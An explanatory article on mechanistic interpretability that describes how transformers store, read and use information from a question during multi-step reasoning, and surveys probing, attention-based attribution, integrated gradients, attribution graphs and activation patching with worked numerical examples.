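# Where transformers lose information from the question during multi-step reasoning

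## How a transformer stores and reads the question

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Given a problem in arithmetic or logic, most current models write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving an answer. Nearly all of these models are transformers, in which every new piece of text can draw on the text before it, including the question. But models sometimes write steps that no longer fit the question, or answers that don't account for one of its conditions. Researchers have begun to trace where in the network information from the question is lost. Their evidence comes almost entirely from models whose weights anyone can download, with at most a few tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Far less is public about the internals of the largest commercial models.

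Suppose a model is asked "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5. How many are left?" and writes the trace "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7." It needs the 3 and the 4 from the question to write the 12, but after that it no longer needs either number. The 5 isn't in the trace until the model writes it after the minus sign, so the model has to fetch it from the question at that point. The 7 then follows from the trace alone.

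### Vectors, layers and heads

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The question tokens here are roughly "Tom", "has", "3", "boxes" and so on. Each token gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes its value after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

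$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \sum_{c} \Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and each $\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$ is the output of one component $c$ in layer $\ell'$. An early layer's output stays in the sum unless a later component cancels or outweighs it.

The components are of two sorts. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one token's vector at a time, with no access to any other token. All traffic between tokens therefore runs through the attention heads, of which each layer has several. A head computes three vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position $t$ it compares that token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and returns a weighted average of their values. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language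 Models* (2024) gives the formula in matrix form; for a single token it reads

$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so a head can put more weight on one token only by putting less on the others. At the minus sign in the pens trace, a head whose query matches the key at "5" will copy the value from "5" into the residual stream of the minus sign. Later layers can then turn it into a prediction.

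The model predicts the next token from the final vector, which the last layer produces. An unembedding layer converts this vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

### The question's vectors stay fixed

The condition $j \le t$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a token read only itself and earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard design, documented for early GPT models and for Gemini and implied by Anthropic's publications for Claude. As a result, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) state in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. The vectors at "5" are therefore the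 same whatever the model goes on to write.

Everyday software relies on this when it stores each token's keys and values at every layer in a key-value cache, which avoids recomputing the whole text for every new token. The open-source program vLLM, which runs language models, also reuses these stored vectors for any new request that begins with the same text. According to its documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching*, this "won't change model outputs". vLLM identifies each block of the cache using only the tokens in the block and the tokens before it.

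The model encodes the question once, before it writes the first token of reasoning, and every later step reads the same stored vectors. The vectors don't fade or get overwritten, as information can in a recurrent network that compresses all past text into a memory of fixed size. Some systems delete entries from the cache to save memory, but while the cache is whole, any loss of information from the question at step forty comes from how the model reads or uses the vectors at that step, or from how it encoded the question at the start.

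Encoding can go wrong partly because the mask also applies inside the question. When the model computes the vectors at "5", it can use "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away" but not "How many are left?" Those vectors can record that 5 is the number Tom gives away, but not that the user wants the remainder. If the question had ended "How many did he give away?", the vectors at "5" would be the same, and only the vectors at later tokens would differ.

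During reasoning, only the text after the question grows, and it carries results from one pass through the network to the next. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that within one pass through a network of $L$ layers, a vector reads only from the layer below, so information travels at most $L$ steps. If the model works out the 12 in a late layer, the early layers of that pass cannot use it. Writing "12" makes the result available to the first layer of the next pass. A survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Opening the Black Box*, describes written steps as external memory in this sense, and covers work on "iteration heads", attention heads that focus on the model's own earlier tokens and carry interim results forward.

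The reasoning trace matters a lot on hard problems. When He and colleagues erased the finished trace before the model answered, but left the question in place, the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. Shuffling the tokens of the trace did as much harm as erasing it, but shuffling its sentences did none. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lost information from the question, because the model may have had too few passes to work the answer out. A model that writes "3 × 4 = 14" has likewise made a multiplication error, not lost information from the question.

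### Not stored, not read, not used

Suppose the model writes "12 − 4 = 8" instead of subtracting 5. The 5 could have been lost at three points. It may be *not stored*, meaning that the question's vectors lack it in a form that later layers can extract, perhaps because they hold the number without its link to "gives away". It may be *not read*, meaning that the vectors at "5" hold the right information but no head copies it to the minus sign. Or it may be *not used*, meaning that the 5 reaches the residual stream of the minus sign but the logits are still higher for 4.

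To tell these apart, researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier (usually linear) trained to predict some fact from a model's vectors. If a probe finds the 5 in the question's vectors, the model stored it. If a probe then fails to find the 5 at the minus sign, that suggests a failure of reading, and the evidence is stronger if supplying the missing information there corrects the answer. In a failure of use, the 5 is present at the minus sign, but replacing it with a 6 in the vector there doesn't change the output. A probe can't show this lack of effect, because testing for it requires changing the vector and running the rest of the network. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available but not whether it has a causal role.

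Probes can also miss information that a model stores, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in which three decoders all failed to find the answer in a model's vectors. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, researchers could still steer the output with a vector representing the task.

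### Why almost nothing is missing from the vectors

In the strictest sense, a transformer almost always stores the whole question. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same final vector at the last token. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth (specifically, real-analytic) components, starting parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training for a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

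The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic because the model's components are, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw lands in with probability zero. One parameter setting that gives the prompts different final vectors is enough to rule out the first case. Such a setting always exists, because if the prompts first differ at some earlier token, a single head can put almost all its weight on that token. Training does not change this result, because a step of gradient descent does not map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

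Nikolaou and colleagues tested the theorem on 100,000 prompts. They compared about 5 billion pairs and found no two prompts with the same vector. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, including one with 70 billion parameters, although the theorem does not cover rounded weights.

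They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reverses the mapping. It recovers the tokens from left to right, using those already recovered to test candidates for the next one until a candidate reproduces the observed vector at that position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Using a different search on the same model, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly when they let the search consider enough candidates. Someone with the vectors for the pens question could recover it word for word, including the 5.

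The theorem guarantees that "gives away 5" and "gives away 6" produce different vectors, but not that the model uses the difference. It applies even to an untrained network with random weights, which cannot subtract. The difference between the vectors may be tiny, or lie along directions that no head or MLP block responds to, in which case the model will write the same next token for both.

There is also the matter of where the information sits. SIPIT needs the vectors at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work, and Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, found how little can be got out of it in practice. Badger froze a language model and trained a second network to reconstruct the input from the last token's final vector:

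| Model | Tokens recovered, 16-token texts | Tokens recovered, 512-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 5.6% |

For comparison, in Badger's own small transformers the figure at 512 tokens was 5.0% after training to predict the next token and 4.7% with no training. In principle the last vector identifies the whole text, but a decoder given about a day of computing time on a modern graphics processor extracts almost none of it. Badger argues that this is expected, because predicting the next token usually takes only a handful of earlier tokens and training doesn't reward packing the rest into one vector. The models are small, and a better decoder might extract more. Still, the result is consistent with how the cache works. A transformer doesn't need to keep the whole question in its last vector because it can read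 the stored vectors, so much depends on whether it reads them at the right moment.

A more powerful decoder would not establish which information the model uses, either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. A weak probe can miss information the model relies on, but a strong enough probe can itself perform the computation being attributed to the model. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, though these are only a sensible compromise.

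### Present at the answer, absent from the output

Some of the most direct evidence that a model can carry information from the question without using it comes from a simple task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026). Each prompt set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for KEY1. The words came from a list of about 50. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly only 20% of the time. On trials where it named a wrong word from the list, a linear probe on the final layer at the answering position recovered the right word 74% of the time, against 2% by chance.

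At layer 18, halfway up the network, the same kind of probe scored only 8%. The value probably arrives late, with few layers left to act on it. When Karim and colleagues copied internal vectors from successful runs into failing ones, late attention layers tended to restore the right value and late MLP blocks tended to corrupt it. Adding 512 tokens of filler lowered the final-layer probe's score from 74% to 39%, and from 35% to 12% in a harder variant that keeps reassigning the same key. As far as a probe can show, the model's failures seem to shift from not using the value to not reading it as the gap widens.

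Karim and colleagues define this formally. Let $V$ be the correct value, $H$ the vector at the answering position and $Y$ the candidate the model chooses. The available information is the mutual information $I(V;H)$, which measures how much $H$ reveals about $V$. The used information is $I(V;Y)$, and the model's routing efficiency is the used information divided by the available information. A ratio near zero means that the vector contains the answer but the model's choice hardly reflects it.

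A transformer's vectors can contain an answer that its output does not show. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes an example from the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. Early in training, a probe could identify from the model's vectors whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own output layer could not yet do so. The information lay along a direction that the probe read but the output layer did not yet respond to.

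A low routing efficiency does not, however, show where the information was lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The correct answer is $Z$, the final vector equals $Z$, and the logits for answers 0 and 1 are $0$ and $Z-2$. The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0, and a probe on the vector is right every time the model is wrong. By the definition above, the model uses none of the information in the vector. Yet $Z$ can be recovered exactly from the second logit, so the information is lost only when the model picks the answer with the higher logit.

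The fairer comparison is between a decoder that reads the final vector and one that reads the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran it on a matching task much like the one with the keys. On the 193 errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, they detected no advantage for the decoder that read the vector. The test was small, with 20 training examples per answer, so it could have missed a modest loss of information between the vector and the logits.

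At one layer of the same model, they also pushed the vector away from the model's answer and towards the one the probe had found, then let the remaining layers run. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The later layers could evidently use the information in that form, but the experiment does not show that the model relies on the same direction without the intervention.

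## Attribution: scoring how much the reasoning draws on the question

While probes test whether a model's vectors contain a piece of information, attribution methods estimate how much the model draws on it when it writes the next token. Most of them leave the model's run unchanged and give every earlier token a score for its contribution to a later prediction. At the minus sign in the pens trace, a good method should give the question's "5" a high score. If $s_{tj}$ is the score of token $j$ for the model's prediction at position $t$, and $Q$ is the set of question tokens, the question's share of the prediction is

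$$R_t = \frac{\sum_{j \in Q} s_{tj}}{\sum_{j \le t} s_{tj}}$$

Some researchers pool attribution scores by reasoning step, as Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) do in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*. Whether or not the scores are pooled this way, the share attributed to the question is only as reliable as the scores themselves.

### Attention weights and value vectors

The simplest score is the attention weight, $s_{tj} = a_{tj}$, usually averaged over heads and layers. It measures token $j$'s share of the total weight in a head's weighted average. The model already computes these weights, so the score takes almost no extra computation. But a head can put a large weight on a token and copy almost nothing from it.

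Raw attention will overstate the question's share if a question token is an attention sink, a token (often the first in the text) that attracts a lot of attention while carrying little information. A head's weights must sum to one even when it has nothing useful to copy. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that, in the extreme case, a head that puts all its weight on one token outputs that token's value vector, so it leaves the residual stream unchanged only if that vector is zero. Trained models come close to this. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports small value vectors at sinks in several model families, including LLaMA and OLMo.

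Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), which is to multiply the weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

$$s_{tj} = a_{tj}\,\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it into the residual stream. Suppose a head at the minus sign has these weights:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product |
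|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "5" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| "4" | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The first token gets most of the attention and contributes the least.

A length is never negative, though, so this score loses the sign. If the vector from "4" points the opposite way to the vector from "5", it cancels half of the 5's effect, and the table would look the same. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, restore the sign by projecting each weighted vector onto the attention layer's output $o_t$:

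$$c_{tj} = a_{tj}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_t \rVert}\,\cos(o_t, \tilde v_j)$$

These contributions sum to one over all heads and tokens, and a negative contribution means that the token opposes the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in $c_{tj}$ for tokens after the first. Weight and length together explained 58%, while weight and angle together explained 83%. For the first token, the weight alone explained only 8%.

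Cunningham and Cirone tested which score best identifies the tokens that matter by deleting the value vectors that each score ranked highest or lowest, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The projection, ranked by absolute size, was the best guide to how much a deletion would harm the model's predictions, followed by weight times length and then raw attention. They also found that sinks affect the model's predictions. The first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, and shrinking them made predictions worse.

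All of these scores measure what a head reads within one attention layer. They don't account for later layers, which may not use that information or may cancel it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they don't. Across a range of language tasks, they found that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of a token's importance. They could also find very different weights that led to the same prediction, which makes it hard to call the original weights the reason for it.

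Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the rest of the model into account. They proposed four tests. When they found alternative attention weights that left the predictions intact, those weights still did badly on a simple diagnostic using frozen weights from trained models. So the existence of alternatives doesn't prove that the learned attention weights are uninformative. A later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), adds that changing attention weights without retraining the model can bias the evaluation, and describes the dispute as unlikely to end soon.

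Bastings and Filippova asked in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) why researchers use attention to rank input tokens by their importance to a prediction when other methods exist for that purpose.

The 2019 exchange concerned recurrent networks, so it doesn't carry over directly to transformers with hundreds of heads. But Bastings and Filippova's point applies here, because scoring the question's share of a prediction means measuring input importance. An attention weight is good evidence of where a head reads, but a poor measure of how much the prediction depends on what it read. Cunningham and Cirone's deletion results support this for current models.

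### Multiplying attention by its gradient

To bring in the later layers, researchers pick a number that describes the prediction, such as the logit or log-probability of the token "5", and call it $F$. The gradient $\partial F / \partial a_{tj}$ is the rate at which $F$ changes as one attention weight changes, with the effects passing through every later layer. Multiplying it by the weight gives the score

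$$s_{tj} = a_{tj}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{tj}}$$

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, derives scores of this form from a first-order approximation. Setting a quantity to zero changes $F$ by roughly minus the quantity times its gradient. The score therefore estimates how much $F$ would fall if the head stopped attending to that token, and a negative score means $F$ would rise. One backward pass gives the scores for all heads and layers.

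The estimate relies on the slope at a single point, and that slope can be zero even when the effect is large. Suppose $F$ rises by 2 for each unit of attention to "5" until the weight reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. At a weight of 0.8, the gradient and the score are both zero, although removing the attention would lower $F$ from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and it tends to give low scores to the tokens the model relies on most securely.

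Gradients are also noisy, so researchers usually average the scores over many prompts to get a stable ranking. If they average absolute values, they lose the sign again. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components by intervening on them, because a later layer can offset an effect that looks large.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the slope over the whole path from zero attention to the actual weight. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied the method to attention in BERT, an early transformer. If $A$ is a head's full table of attention weights, the score is

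$$s_{tj} = a_{tj}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a_{tj}}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{a_{tj}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial a_{tj}}$$

The sum on the right approximates the integral by scaling the table to $1/m$, $2/m$ and so on up to its full size, and adding the gradients taken at each step. In the saturated example with $m = 4$, the weight passes through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where the gradients are 2, 2, 0 and 0. These add up to 4, so the score is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. With 20 steps the score is 0.96, and the exact integral is 1, which is the true fall in $F$.

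This is an instance of completeness: the exact scores for all the entries in the table add up to $F(A) - F(0)$. Hao and colleagues used the scores to find BERT's important heads, and could remove the others with only a marginal loss of performance.

The result still depends on the starting point. Zero attention is meant to represent the absence of information, but *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that the other heads and the residual stream remain active, so $F(0)$ doesn't describe a neutral state. If two heads both carry the 5 to the minus sign, zeroing either one may change little, and both can get low scores. The path also passes through attention tables whose rows sum to less than one, which a softmax never produces.

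Integrated gradients is also slow, because every target token needs $m$ forward and backward passes. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the method can take over ten hours to explain a single generation of 5,000 tokens.

### Why direct scores understate the question's part

All five scores measure the direct contribution of one token to one prediction. In the pens trace, the final "7" depends on the "12" and the "5" that the model has just written. The question's direct score for the "7" may be close to zero, even though both of those numbers came from the question.

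Suppose an answer draws 0.2 of its score directly on the question and 0.8 on a reasoning step, and that the step itself draws 0.9 on the question. The answer then owes the question

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$$

A one-hop score includes only the 0.2. The remaining 0.08 goes to whatever else the step drew on, such as a general instruction placed before the question.

Pan, Liu and colleagues measured the size of this effect by giving Qwen3-8B a retrieval task in which the answer depended on several items scattered through a long text. They compared runs where the model answered directly with runs where it reasoned first. It answered correctly in both. They then scored the answer's dependence on earlier tokens with AttnLRP, an established one-hop method. When the model reasoned first, the share of the score on tokens it had written rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant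 input tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input fell from 26% to 9%. The model still needed the relevant input to answer, but that input now affected the answer through the reasoning trace.

A low direct share late in a trace doesn't show that the model has lost the question, and a high share isn't always a good sign. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a strong direct path from prompt to answer as a possible shortcut, in which the model answers from the prompt and makes little use of its written reasoning. It compares gradients on prompt tokens with gradients on reasoning tokens to distinguish the two routes.

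The method that Pan, Liu and colleagues propose, FlashTrace, repeats the scoring. It first scores the answer's dependence on all earlier tokens, then uses the scores on the reasoning tokens as weights for a second round, which asks what those tokens depended on. If $w_I^{(k)}$ holds the input tokens' scores in round $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the fraction that falls on reasoning tokens, the total after $K$ further rounds is

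$$w = w_I^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho_j\right) w_I^{(k)}$$

This calculation, with one further round, gave the figure of 0.92. One further round was usually enough in the FlashTrace experiments. On a task that requires following a variable through two reassignments, FlashTrace placed 70% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, against 21% for the best earlier method. The gain on competition mathematics was small. The deletion test used there masks input tokens from the highest-ranked down and tracks how quickly the probability of the original response falls. The area under the resulting probability curve was 0.348 for FlashTrace and 0.354 for the next best method (lower is better).

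### Attribution graphs

CAGE, which stands for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, follows paths of every length. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start from any one-hop method and apply it to each sentence or token the model generates. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that each generated item's incoming scores sum to one. The results form a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of item $j$ on item $i$. Squaring the matrix gives the influence along two-step paths, cubing it gives three-step paths, and so on. The total is

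$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends because text can influence only what comes after it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar sum over path lengths for models that reason about images.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only direct scores, using five one-hop methods and four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured coverage on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. Coverage is the fraction of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For example, coverage rose from 0.230 to 0.425 in Qwen3-8B with a method that masks one sentence at a time, but fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151, in Llama 3 8B with integrated gradients.

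The deletion tests are stronger evidence than coverage, which rewards an even spread that averaging over many paths may produce by itself. CAGE won all 40 deletion tests on the word problems, with an average improvement of 16%. It also won all 40 that Walker and Ewetz report for the two 8-billion-parameter models on two other datasets, with an average improvement of 11%.

CAGE cannot show that the prompt as a whole has lost influence. Each generated token's incoming scores sum to 1, and only prompt tokens have no incoming scores, so all influence traces back to the prompt. The prompt's total is therefore 1 for every generated token, even when the reasoning no longer addresses the problem. In the worked example, the question gets 0.92 and the instruction before it gets 0.08. CAGE can still show that one condition in the question has a smaller share than another.

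### FlowTracer

FlowTracer looks for the tokens that carry information from the question to the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, build a graph from attention weights averaged over heads and over the middle third of the layers. The weight $W_{ik}$ of the edge from token $i$ to a later token $k$ is the attention that $k$ pays to $i$. Many of these edges lead to text that never affects the answer, so they compute how well each token can reach it, working backwards from the answer:

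$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The new weights $W'_{ik}$ leaving any token sum to one. Suppose the minus sign attends to the question's "5" with weight 0.3 and has $h = 0.5$, while a stray comma attends to it with weight 0.6 and has $h = 0.1$. If no other token attends to the 5, then $h(5) = 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21$. The minus sign receives 71% of the flow from the 5 and the comma receives 29%, although the comma's attention weight is twice as large. FlowTracer then divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens, sends it forward along these weights, and records how much passes through each token.

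Dong and colleagues tested the ranking on Qwen3-4B-Base with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and let the model generate again:

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking clearly picks out tokens that matter. But the table has no row for the tokens with the highest raw attention, so it doesn't show that following paths works better than ranking by attention alone. Many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks, which often act as sinks. Removing a sink can disrupt a model regardless of what information the sink carries, which is why Cunningham and Cirone left sinks out of their deletion tests. Some of the effect in the table may come from this disruption.

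One training experiment does compare flow with raw attention. Reinforcement learning usually rewards or penalises every token of a response equally. Dong and colleagues gave the 40% of tokens with the highest flow one and a half times the usual weight. With responses of about 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 43.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 39.4% with equal weights and 41.3% when the tokens were chosen by raw attention. Favouring the 40% with the lowest flow gave 37.8%. In Qwen3-4B, weighting tokens in proportion to their flow gave 28.7%, against 37.1% with equal weights, so the ranking of tokens by flow is more trustworthy than the flow values themselves.

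FlowTracer, like CAGE, fixes the total in advance. One unit of flow enters at the question and all of it reaches the answer, however little the model used the question. The scores can therefore show which tokens carry the flow, but not whether information was lost along the way.

### A total that can change

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measures the total effect of the question tokens under study on the response's log-probability. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original question and once with each of those tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the difference in log-probability, $\Delta F$, among the tokens. $\Delta F$ is small if masking the tokens hardly changes the response's probability.

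To divide it, DeltaTrace works back through the network, using the actual change between the two runs at each operation, whereas ordinary gradients use the slope at one point. In the saturated example, $F$ rises from 0 to 1 as the weight rises from 0 to 0.8. The slope between those points is 1.25, and multiplying it by the weight's change, $1.25 \times 0.8$, gives the full effect of 1 without integration. When two multiplied quantities both change, the method splits their joint effect equally. If an attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3, their product rises by 1.6, and each gets credit for 0.8. Other splits would also add up to the right total, so the division among tokens is partly a convention.

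$\Delta F$ measures the question's effect only on the part of the response being scored. If that part is just the final "7", masking the question may make little difference because the trace still contains "12 − 5". Liang and colleagues therefore score the reasoning and the answer together in their deletion tests, which also captures the question's effect on the numbers in the trace.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result in 10 of 13 deletion tests. On competition mathematics, it scored 0.232 against FlashTrace's 0.349 (lower is better). FlashTrace remained ahead on the three tasks that require looking up several keys at once. These tests measure how well a method ranks the input tokens, so it is still untested whether a fall in $\Delta F$ marks the point where a model stops using the question.

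## Causal tracing and activation patching: testing the flow by intervention

To test an attribution score, researchers change something inside the model and see what happens to the answer. They usually compare a clean run, in which the model answers correctly, with a corrupted run, in which they have altered part of the question. They then copy single vectors from one run to the other, or cut single connections between tokens. Causal tracing repeats these interventions across layers and token positions to show where the information affects the answer.

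### Adding noise to the question

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used noise to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its vectors at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, so the model will probably stop predicting "Seattle".
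3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer. All later computation continues from there.

If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored vector are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

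Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They hypothesised that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall the fact at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies it to the end of the prompt.

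Researchers can also add noise at a later layer. If they add it to the question's hidden vectors at layer 20, the lower layers have already processed the question intact, so the noise damages only what the higher layers read. They have also used noise to study answers that drift from the question.

In the pens problem, adding noise to the "5" would show whether the model's answer depends on that token, but not what the model uses it for, because the noise hides both that the token is a number and which number it is.

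### Patching a clean vector into a corrupted run

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends swapping the token for a similar one instead. Suppose the model answers the pens question without writing a trace. In the clean question, Tom gives away 5 pens, and the answer is 7. In the corrupted question, he gives away 6, and the answer is 6. The questions have the same number of tokens and differ in only one, so every difference between the runs comes from that token.

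Researchers usually measure the effect with the logit difference, here the logit of "7" minus the logit of "6". Suppose it is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. They now run the corrupted question again, overwrite one vector with its clean counterpart, and get +1.5. The recovered share is

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

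A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference for "7". The share can also be negative or greater than 1.

Repeating the patch across the model gives the map. In a model with 30 layers it might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Vector patched | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boxes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "5" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
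| Last token before the answer | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Patching "boxes" has no effect because that token comes before the number, so its vectors are the same in both runs. In the lowest layers, patching "5" restores the original output almost completely, since information about the number hasn't reached any other token yet. By layer 25, information about the 6 has already reached the last token, so correcting the vector at the number's position comes too late. Attention heads probably carry the number to the last token in the layers where the patching effect moves there from "5". Some of that information may pass through other tokens, such as the question mark.

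The corrupted question determines what the map shows. Changing 5 to 6 traces the number, while changing "gives away" to "picks up" traces the operation, because the answer becomes 17. Neither swap will reveal heads that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that detect that the answer must be a number.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises starting with whole residual vectors and then moving to the outputs of single heads and MLP blocks. The last stage is path patching, in which the patch affects only one chosen later component. This can show whether a head that reads the 5 acts on the answer directly or through another head.

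### The reverse patch

Researchers can also run the clean question and insert a vector from the corrupted run. Suppose this reverse patch, applied to the vector from the last example, lowers the logit difference from +3 to +2. It then removes only 17% of the gap between the runs, although the clean patch recovered 75% of it.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why both results can be right. A clean patch tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and a reverse patch tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If two heads each carry the 5 to the last token and either is enough, a clean patch to one restores the answer, but a reverse patch to one does little because the other still supplies the 5.

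The opposite can happen when the model needs two pieces at once. In one of their examples, a hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring only one doesn't recover the answer. Corrupting either one in the clean run does break the answer, so only the reverse patch reveals both pieces.

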